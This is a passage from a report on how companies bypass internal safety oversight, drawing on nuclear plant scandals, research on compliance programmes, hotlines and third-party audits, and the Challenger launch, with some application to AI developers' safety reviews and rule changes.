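Prosecutors also charged individuals. A jury convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager, of lying, and he was sentenced to four months of home confinement and three years' probation (Justice Department, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying*, 2008). An NRC licensing board later overturned his ban from the industry because it was not persuaded that he had known the statements were false, but his conviction stood. Another jury convicted Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer, of concealing information from the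 NRC (Justice Department, *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2008). His supporters said that he had pressed for a fuller cleaning in 2000 and had become a scapegoat. A contractor was acquitted. The NRC also barred the plant's former technical services director from NRC-licensed work (NRC, 2006).

The task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC, and senior officials endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. FirstEnergy fitted a new lid and replaced the plant's management. The NRC let the reactor restart in March 2004 on condition that outsiders assessed the plant every year for five years. In 2009, after reviewing 20 outside assessments, NRC officials were satisfied. In 2010 an inspection required by the new NRC rules found cracked nozzles in the replacement lid before serious corrosion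 could set in.

The parent company seems less likely to have changed. In 2021 it admitted paying bribes to obtain state subsidies for Davis-Besse and another nuclear plant, and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. Its board had fired the chief executive for breaking company policy, but only after federal agents arrested the speaker of the Ohio House.

### Millstone

At Millstone in Connecticut, Northeast Utilities departed from its own safety analysis to shorten refuelling shutdowns. The analysis for the plant's oldest reactor assumed that a normal refuelling would move about a third of the fuel into the storage pool. The company routinely moved all of it, sometimes before the fuel had cooled for the required 250 hours, which put more heat into the pool than the analysis allowed for.

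George Galatis, a senior engineer, objected in 1992 that Northeast Utilities had for years moved the whole core without the analysis and approval that the rules required. He argued with managers and colleagues for more than a year before the company conceded that it needed to deal with the matter, and in August 1995 he petitioned the NRC. The practice was also common at other plants, and the company maintained that it was safe. The NRC approved it that November. The NRC's Inspector General found that agency staff had long known about the practice and had not acted.

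*Time* put Galatis on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors at the site were shut. NRC reviews that year found that managers had repeatedly mistreated employees who raised concerns. The NRC ordered the company to hire outside monitors to oversee how it handled such concerns, and required a vote of its commissioners before any reactor could restart. Two restarted, in 1998 and 1999, and the oldest never did. In 1999 the company pleaded guilty to 25 felonies and agreed to pay $10 million, although the charges concerned false records of operators' training and water pollution, not refuelling. The NRC lifted its order on employee concerns in 1999. Another company, Dominion, bought the site in 2001, so the effect of the monitors is hard to separate from that of the new owner.

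### Sellafield

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), the state-owned company that ran Sellafield in north-west England, made fuel pellets from uranium and plutonium for a Japanese customer, Kansai Electric. A laser measured every pellet. Workers also had to check the diameters of a sample of pellets from each batch and record the figures on a computer. Some of them copied figures from earlier batches instead. The work was tedious, the software made copying easy, and the plant, which had been built to demonstrate the process, was under pressure to produce commercial fuel.

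BNFL's own quality control staff noticed in August 1999 that figures from different batches looked too similar. The internal check worked, but late, since British inspectors later traced the copying back to 1996. The company then made a worse decision when it told Kansai that fuel already on its way to Japan was unaffected, an assurance it had to withdraw in December. The inspectors thought the fuel was safe to use because the laser measurements were genuine, but they blamed a systematic failure of management as well as the workers.

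BNFL dismissed several workers, and its chief executive resigned in February 2000. The company paid Kansai about £40 million in compensation and shipped the fuel back to Britain in 2002. The plant that took over commercial production closed after 2011, so the repaired controls were tested only briefly. Other controls at Sellafield have since failed. In 2024 a court fined the site's current operator £332,500 for cybersecurity offences, including failing to arrange required annual checks of its systems. In June 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee raised concerns about the site's workplace culture and its use of non-disclosure agreements.

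### Le Creusot

The Creusot forge in France makes large steel parts for reactors. For decades its staff kept some manufacturing files marked with two lines. Some of these files contained test results or other details that did not match the records the forge gave its customers and the regulator. The customers and the regulator could inspect their records carefully and still find nothing wrong, because they did not see the marked files.

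The discovery began in 2014, when tests found too much carbon in parts of the vessel for a new reactor at Flamanville, which could make the steel less tough. The French regulator, ASN, then asked the forge's owner, Areva, to review its past work. ASN was not satisfied with the first review and demanded a longer one. In spring 2016, Areva disclosed about 400 marked files, some dating from the 1960s, but said it had found no threat to the safety of the parts in use. ASN eventually accepted most of the parts, but one reactor, Fessenheim 2, stayed shut for nearly two years because of a steam generator part.

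The forge resumed work for French reactors in 2018, after Areva reorganised it and ASN inspected the changes. That year ASN also opened a channel for whistleblowers and began looking for fraud more directly. ASN has continued to receive reports of suspected falsification at nuclear suppliers, which may mean that fraud persists, that people have become more willing to report it, or both.

### Watts Bar

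In November 2015 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, was starting up a reactor at its Watts Bar plant. Operators had doubts about going ahead with part of a cooling system out of service. They had the authority to stop and were expected under the rules to use it, but they felt pressure from managers outside the control room and continued. The water level in part of the reactor's cooling system then rose higher than they expected, but nobody was hurt.

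Employees took their concerns to the NRC, which told TVA in March 2016 that operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns and that people outside the control room were exerting undue influence over them. TVA's Inspector General, whose office is independent of management, criticised the company's first attempt to explain the causes. In 2020 the NRC proposed fining TVA about $900,000 over the startup, partly because TVA had given the agency inaccurate information.

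TVA had promised to improve in 2009, when it accepted an NRC order after earlier cases of alleged retaliation. In 2017, the NRC issued another order because TVA had not fully carried out the first.

### Who found the problem

| Case | How the bypass worked | Who found it | What changed, and whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Reviewers accepted warning signs; staff misled the NRC about inspections | A repair crew, during work the NRC had demanded | Stricter lid inspections, which caught new cracks in 2010 |
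| Millstone, 1996 | Refuelling outside the safety analysis; reprisals against objectors | An employee, who went to the NRC | Outside monitors until 1999, then a new owner |
| Sellafield, 1999 | Workers copied measurements | BNFL's quality control staff | New managers and a new plant; other controls failed later |
| Le Creusot, 2016 | The forge kept some records from customers and the regulator | Areva, in a review the regulator demanded | Reorganised forge and a whistleblower channel; reports of fraud at suppliers continue |
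| Watts Bar, from 2015 | Managers pressed operators, who feared to object; TVA gave the NRC inaccurate information | Employees and the NRC | A second order after TVA had not fully met the first |

Of the five sets of internal checkers, only BNFL's staff found the problem without outside prompting. They compared the figures with one another instead of checking whether the forms were complete. Likewise, the problem at Le Creusot emerged after someone tested the metal, and the one at Davis-Besse after someone had to work on the nozzle. The Davis-Besse auditors were as independent as the rules could make them, but they would have learned more from looking at the film than from the report they read.

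## Do compliance programmes and training reduce violations?

Studies across many companies suggest that a compliance programme makes little difference by itself. Checks by outsiders whom the company neither chooses nor pays seem to help more. The evidence is thin given how much companies spend on compliance. Only a few of the studies are experiments, and those cover pollution, workplace injuries and computer security, not drugs or nuclear plants.

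The effect of compliance programmes is hard to measure, mainly because companies usually decide for themselves whether to have one. A careful company may adopt a programme because its managers already respect the law, which makes programmes look more effective than they are. A company that prosecutors have just caught may also adopt one, which makes them look less effective. A good programme also uncovers violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so a company's recorded violations can rise even as its conduct improves.

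### Symbolic compliance

Some scholars suspect that many programmes are symbolic, meaning that a company sets up the visible parts, such as a code of conduct and a compliance office, to show that it takes the law seriously, but runs its business as before. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea in the early 1990s from American employment law. Civil rights laws banned discrimination but said little about what employers had to do, so employers created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures as signs of good faith. Edelman later argued that judges had come to accept these offices as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked.

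In *Cosmetic Compliance*, Krawiec (2003) applied the argument to corporate law in general, including the rules that reward companies for an "effective" programme. Krawiec found little evidence that programmes deter misconduct and warned that they may be mostly for show. Directors have a similar incentive. *In Search of Effective Ethics and Compliance Programs* (2014) notes that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system they consider adequate.

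Compliance professionals tend to find this scepticism odd. Kaplan's *A 30-Year Experiment in Ethics and Compliance* defends programmes more by logic than by proof, and quotes another lawyer, Joe Murphy, who answers the question "does compliance work" by asking whether management works. He has a point, since a large company can hardly obey the law without some system for doing so. But economists have tested whether management works. Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to a random selection of Indian textile plants, and reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) that productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. Research on whole compliance programmes has mostly relied on surveys and official records rather than experiments.

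### Programmes inside companies

*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared the compliance programmes of about a hundred large American companies with their records of workplace safety violations. Companies with fuller programmes did not have fewer violations, but companies with declining profits had more.

This fits the theory of symbolic compliance, but the study is a weak test of it. A general ethics programme may mostly cover bribery and conflicts of interest rather than workplace hazards such as unguarded machines. Companies with bad safety records may also have expanded their programmes in response.

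Parker and Nielsen's *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* surveyed 999 of the largest Australian businesses about competition and consumer protection law. The Australian regulator had encouraged companies to adopt compliance programmes since 1991, and had sometimes forced them to. Their *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009) used the survey to examine whether having the formal parts of a programme was associated with managing compliance better in practice. It found that the formal parts made some difference, but that managers' values and the company's resources also mattered, whatever formal system the company had. This counts against the view that programmes are only for show. But the companies described their own behaviour, and the study measured how they managed compliance, not how often they broke the law.

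California offers a better test, because it has required nearly every employer to have an injury prevention programme since 1991. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff and colleagues, RAND, 2012) examined what happened to injuries after inspectors cited employers under the rule. Injuries did not fall when the citation was only for lacking the written document, but they fell by more than 20 per cent over the next two years when it was for failing to do what the programme required, such as training workers or investigating accidents. Inspectors issued few citations of the second kind, and some of these workplaces may have had an unusually bad year before the visit. Still, the contrast suggests that inspectors achieve little by asking for the document alone.

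### Training

Attendance figures cannot show whether training is worthwhile, as Harvey points out in *Compliance program management* (2010). A test at the end of a course can show what staff learned, but they may not apply it on the job, as happened after the boric acid course at Davis-Besse.

The best research is on workplace safety. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson et al., 2012) covered 22 randomised trials. It found strong evidence that training changed how people worked, for instance whether they used protective equipment, but not enough evidence that it reduced injuries or illness. The trials may have missed a reduction, since serious injuries are rare and a trial has to be very large to detect a change. But a company cannot assume that safer habits in the weeks after a course will lead to fewer accidents.

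*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) measured conduct directly. Over eight months, the researchers sent more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system fake phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual course were no less likely to fall for them. The researchers also randomly assigned some employees to receive a short lesson whenever they clicked a bad link. This group's failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of employees who got no lesson. Most employees who were shown a lesson spent a minute or less on the page, so the experiment is better evidence about training that people skip than about training they have to work through.

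More demanding training may do better. American investment advisers must pass an exam, and in 2010 the share of its questions on rules and ethics fell. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers at the same firm, in the same place and year, who had taken different versions. Those who had taken the version with more ethics questions were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct later. The advisers were not randomly assigned to a version, and people may study harder for an exam that decides whether they can work than for an annual slideshow.

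Trials usually test training that teaches people to recognise a hazard or a rule. In many of the drug and nuclear cases, staff already knew the rule, but a manager wanted them to ignore it. The most important training for internal oversight would make employees more willing to refuse, or managers more willing to listen, but researchers know much less about whether courses do this.

### Hotlines

At any company, as at a nuclear plant, a low number of reports may mean that there are few problems or that staff are afraid to report them. Suppose staff at one company report 60 of its 100 problems, while staff at another report 15 of 150. The first company receives four times as many reports even though it has fewer problems. Its managers don't know about 40 problems, compared with 135 at the second company.

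In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies whose staff used the system more had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. In their 2018 figures, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less paid in settlements over three years. The anti-corruption research centre U4 notes that more reports were also associated with fewer and smaller government fines. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch explain that a high number of reports reflects managers' efforts to address problems before they become lawsuits.

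Another explanation is that well-run companies have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. The heavier users in the study were typically older and more profitable. Every company in the data had bought a reporting system, so the study cannot show what happens to a company without one.

The results do suggest that executives should worry about a hotline that receives no reports. In an article on the website of NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline company that supplied the data, the researchers write that many executive teams had told their compliance officers they wanted zero reports. A company can easily get zero reports by not telling staff the hotline exists. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30 per cent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

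A hotline also needs someone to act on the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which a reporting system could do more harm than good when punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant. According to the paper, punishment in real companies is usually like this. A laboratory game leaves out much of what an employee would consider before reporting a manager, but field experiments on hotlines are rare.

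### Responsible Care

Industry associations can also write rules for their members, as the American Chemical Manufacturers Association did with Responsible Care in 1989. The public had lost trust in the industry, particularly after a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing pollution but did not specify an amount. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members said the approach had "no iron fist," and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

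King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Plants had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government each year. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was and added them up to get a plant's emissions, E. They then estimated how much a plant of the same size, s, in the same line of business would normally emit in that year:

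E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

The difference, E − E*, shows whether a plant was dirtier or cleaner than expected. Without this adjustment, a large plant would look worse than a small one just because it produced more.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be large, well known and dirtier than similar companies that did not join, and they improved more slowly. The evidence for slower improvement weakened when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, because that method relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not sped up its members' improvement than that it had slowed it down.

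The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have pushed non-members to improve by drawing attention to them. They acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, or might already have made the easiest cuts. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the trade association replied that it had since replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification.

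Later research with a different method found a worse result for pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that did not, they used facts that made a company more likely to join but should not otherwise have affected its plants' pollution, such as whether it had belonged to the association before Responsible Care began. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants. The estimate could be wrong if those facts affected pollution in other ways.

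But the same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent from an implied baseline of about 4.3. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66, or about 15 per cent of that baseline. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

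If both findings are right, the difference may come from who bears the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its workers, whereas routine emissions mostly affect people outside the plant. For this reason, Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a voluntary programme to work better against accidents than against routine emissions.

In 2005 the association began to require outside certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members and non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit, but certification clearly did not produce a large one.

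### When companies keep their promises

King and Lenox thought that Responsible Care needed penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrasted the programme with INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, which had twice shown its assessments to the NRC. The NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had publicly committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to do so.

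These results suggest that a company may make a promise for appearance's sake and later keep it because inspectors are around. But they are discouraging for corporate integrity agreements, because drug companies sign these under threat of exclusion and after a serious offence. Close monitoring under the agreements may partly make up for this. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement."

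Their study has the usual problem that regulators choose where to inspect. Heavily inspected plants may differ from others in ways that also affect their behaviour, and inspectors find more violations where they inspect more. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoids this problem. California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, and the paper compares 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. No comparable experiment has shown a similar gain from an internal compliance programme alone.

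### Who pays the checker?

Governments often rely on private auditors because they have too few inspectors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested whether it matters who chooses and pays these auditors. The experiment provides the strongest causal evidence on how to organise private checking.

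Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. They needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificate every two years, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and could close a polluting plant or cut off its water and electricity.

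But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator did not trust the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one with four changes:

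1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

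The repeat visits made cheating risky even though most readings went unchecked. If each plant had an independent one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who invented the figures for ten plants had an 89 per cent chance of the colleges revisiting at least one of them.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the chimneys' actual emissions. The figures below are for airborne particles, and "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

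| Share of readings just under the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Engineering colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings. The new system reduced false passes by about 80 per cent, though the table shows that some auditors still understated pollution.

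Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest auditors. The old rules on qualifications and rotation had not worked because an auditor's income still depended on pleasing the plant.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than plants in the old one, a difference that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

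The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator was far more likely to threaten them with closure or cut off their utilities. It did so in over 70 per cent of cases when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when a plant was less than 50 per cent over. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, so honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

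The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. About 30 per cent of plants in both groups submitted no audit in the first year. Over a longer period, the colleges might also have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

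Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. The method works best when someone else can repeat the measurement. An outside laboratory could similarly rerun an AI developer's test for dangerous capabilities, but measurement alone could not settle whether the company was right to release the model.

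## Under what conditions do companies bypass internal oversight?

The drug and nuclear cases and the studies of many companies suggest seven conditions that make companies more likely to bypass internal oversight. An outsider with access to a company could check for each condition before anything went wrong.

| Condition | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| Delay is costly | Bonuses or public promises depend on a launch date that leaves no time for a refusal |
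| The team under review decides what to submit | The company's list of launches includes some that never appear in the reviewers' log |
| The reviewer depends on management for pay, staff or facts | The reviewer's fee or budget is smaller than the cost of the checks |
| Authority is unclear | Staff name different people when asked who can stop a decision |
| Detection is unlikely | Nobody outside the team repeats its tests or reads its raw records |
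| Objectors are punished | People who objected leave or miss promotion more often than their colleagues |
| Those bound by the rule can rewrite it | A revision takes effect just before a decision that the old rule would have blocked |

Most of these conditions are still hypotheses. They are drawn largely from failures that became public, and a condition such as costly delay is also present in many launches where the review works. Those successful reviews therefore deserve as much attention as the failures. The Gujarat audit experiment tested the reviewer's dependence and the chance of detection, but it changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

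### When a bypass pays

Consider first a company that cares only about money. A bypass pays if the gain from avoiding delay, G, is greater than the chance of detection, p, times the penalty, F:

G > p × F

Suppose a review would delay a product by 30 days, and each day of delay costs the company $2 million. Bypassing the review then saves the company $60 million (G). If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the penalty must exceed $300 million for the bypass to lose money on average. If the chance is 5 per cent, the penalty must exceed $1.2 billion. California caps fines for frontier AI developers at $1 million per violation, which would offset the savings from avoiding only half a day's delay, even if detection were certain.

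The reviewers might also block the product entirely. If the chance of that is one in ten and the product is worth $1 billion, avoiding them is worth another $100 million, and the penalty must exceed $800 million. The company therefore has the most reason to avoid a review when the reviewers are most likely to reject the product.

The calculation omits several deterrents, including the risk of losing a licence. If detection also brought a one-in-ten chance of losing a $5 billion business, the expected penalty would rise by $500 million, and the original 30-day bypass would no longer be profitable. Customers may also leave a company they no longer trust, and managers may face prosecution. Many people will not break a safety rule even when they expect to get away with it.

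But the calculation also assumes the company acts as one person. A manager who meets the launch date collects a bonus before the shareholders pay the fine. The public learned of Gilead's improper dinners years after they ended, and by then a manager could easily have moved to another company.

Costly delays can also stop people from raising problems. The Ford Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. According to a recollection quoted in Harvard Business Review (2011), when anyone raised a problem that meant delay, Ford executive Lee Iacocca would say, "Read the product objectives and get back to work." He and the other executives were probably not consciously unethical, according to the article.

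AI provides a recent counterexample. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. The delay was to last six weeks, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it if he was not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). A developer will therefore sometimes accept an expensive delay. But Amodei supported this one, so it does not show that a reviewer could have imposed it on him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold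 it back.

Companies sometimes bypass oversight even when they are likely to be caught. Pfizer's sales staff kept promoting Bextra illegally while the company was settling another promotion case with prosecutors.

### Where a review can fail

A review stops a dangerous decision only if someone submits the decision and describes it truthfully, and the reviewers then recognise the danger and hold out against pressure. Suppose the chances of these four steps are 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, each assuming that the previous steps have succeeded:

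0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.27

Out of 100 dangerous decisions, the reviewers see 80 and receive a truthful account of 56. They recognise the danger in about 45 and stop about 27. Replacing them with experts who recognise every danger would raise the number stopped only to 34. Enforcing every refusal would raise it to 45. To stop 90, four equally reliable steps would each have to work more than 97 per cent of the time.

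All four chances probably fall when a lot of money is at stake, but this may not show in a company's overall record. Suppose 90 of the 100 dangerous decisions are minor, and each step works 95 per cent of the time for them, so the review stops 81 per cent of them. If the review stops only 27 per cent of the ten major ones, the company can still truthfully report that it stops 76 per cent of dangerous decisions.

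The first two steps are weakest when the team under review decides what to submit. GAO's fake company got its gel past Coast IRB partly by stating that the FDA had already cleared it. In the same test, however, the other two boards also had only the company's account, and they asked about what was missing from it. A board can therefore expose a misleading submission by asking good questions, but only if the team submits the decision for review at all.

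Reviewers who depend on management may find it harder to notice a danger and to insist that it is real. The Gujarat auditors whom plants chose and paid are one example, and Duflo and colleagues cite others from research on credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. One study found that the team that monitored an agency's existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them. Another compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business to lose.

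Pfizer's torcetrapib trial is the strongest counterexample. The data monitoring committee recommended ending the trial even though Pfizer was paying the committee. But the committee saw the death counts directly, so it did not rely on Pfizer for that information.

Reviews are easier to skip when it is unclear who can waive them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that its chief executive, Sam Altman, once wrongly told her that company lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. This is one person's account of a conversation, but if it is accurate, a written rule on who could waive the review and a signed record of each waiver would have let her check the claim immediately.

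People without formal authority can sometimes get operations stopped. The six engineers at Peach Bottom had no power over the operators, but they got both reactors shut down by going to the NRC. At Watts Bar, operators had clear authority to stop but gave way to managers.

Managers may need to punish only one objector to silence many others. Some people speak up regardless, as George Galatis did at Millstone. Dinesh Thakur reported Ranbaxy to the FDA after leaving the company. Reprisals can therefore lead people to report a problem to outsiders instead of keeping quiet, but this protects the public only if those outsiders have the power to act.

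### Changing the rule

A company can avoid both the review and the penalty by rewriting a rule so that its planned action no longer breaks it. New versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision is not itself a bypass. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each version, so outsiders can check whether a change loosened a rule just before a release that the old rule would have blocked.

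A company can also judge whether it has met its own goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company aimed to find weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with those outsiders' results on biological weapons, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. That conclusion may well be right, but Anthropic set the goal and ran the comparison itself.

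Companies may also try to shape external rules. In October 2026, critics said that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop. In response to the public criticism, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Those who write their own rules do not always weaken them. The American chemical industry's association, for instance, added outside certification to Responsible Care.

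### Bypass without intent

Explaining misconduct by its gains and penalties assumes that someone weighs them. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls this the "amoral calculator" model and argues that the evidence for it is thin. One review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies found careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks in only two. Interviews also suggest that managers seldom think about deterrence. In some studies using hypothetical scenarios, penalties did deter participants in certain situations, but the researchers had told them that the act was illegal and what they might gain or lose. People at work rarely get this information so explicitly.

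Some violations are deliberate. Executives in an American price-fixing case admitted they had known the practice was illegal. But Vaughan points out that price-fixing was normal in their industry, so they may not have thought of it as deviant.

Diane Vaughan's own explanation is the normalisation of deviance, the kind of drift that let acid build up on the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, with popularising the idea. The book examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when a seal in one of its booster rockets failed and all seven people on board died.

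NASA's engineers originally expected no damage to the boosters. When some came back damaged, the engineers treated it as a greater risk, looked for the cause, fixed it, tested the result, and then classified the risk as acceptable. Most flights had no damage of this kind, and each new incident seemed to have its own local cause. Over several years the engineers and managers accepted more and more damage, although no single decision seemed reckless to them.

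NASA also had reviewers outside the team whose job was to find flaws in the team's analysis before each launch. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, so the reviewers relied on the team's briefings and could challenge only what the team presented. The team defended its position with plenty of data, and the reviewers came to agree with it.

On the evening before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a conference call because the forecast was unusually cold. Engineers at the booster contractor advised against launching. They had rushed their charts to meet a deadline they had set themselves, and NASA managers found errors in them. The contractor's staff then left the call to talk privately, and its managers overruled the engineers. When they rejoined the call, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected. Some people with relevant information had stayed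 silent because they thought others were better placed to speak.

After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all previous launches and found a clear link. The engineers had the data to make this comparison but had never done so.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster thought managers had broken rules about reporting safety concerns to their superiors. Vaughan studied NASA's procedures and concluded that the managers had followed the rules, and that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. Even if she is right about the rules, managers chose to keep flying with a fault they did not fully understand. Vaughan argues that schedule pressure influenced what they considered reasonable long before anyone faced an obvious choice between safety and delay.

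Reviewers can look for this kind of drift by comparing each new exception with the original standard. If they compare it only with the previous exception, every step will seem small.

### Rules kept apart from the business

In the Challenger case, people used and trusted the review process. In other cases, a compliance programme may be merely symbolic, with its rules kept separate from the business. Organisational researchers call this decoupling. In *The Dangers of Decoupling*, MacLean and Behnam (2010) studied a large financial services firm where deceptive selling was widespread. The firm's compliance programme was separate from its core business but made the firm look legitimate, which allowed the misconduct to become established practice. The firm eventually lost the trust of outsiders. Purdue's programme against diversion similarly made the company look legitimate to the DEA.

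Decoupling may also change how employees behave. In *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, MacLean, Litzky and Holderness studied 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial industries. Where ethics programmes were more decoupled, employees tended to see them as less legitimate, be more cynical about their employer and behave less ethically. The study found an association, so cynicism may also lead employees to judge their company's programme more harshly.

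Decoupling usually means a gap between a company's policy and its practice. Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* describes another gap, between a company's practice and its goals. An AI developer could run every test in its safety framework, honestly and on time, and still release a dangerous model because the tests measured the wrong thing. An auditor who checked only for compliance with the framework would not detect the problem.

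### Why penalties alone do not cure it

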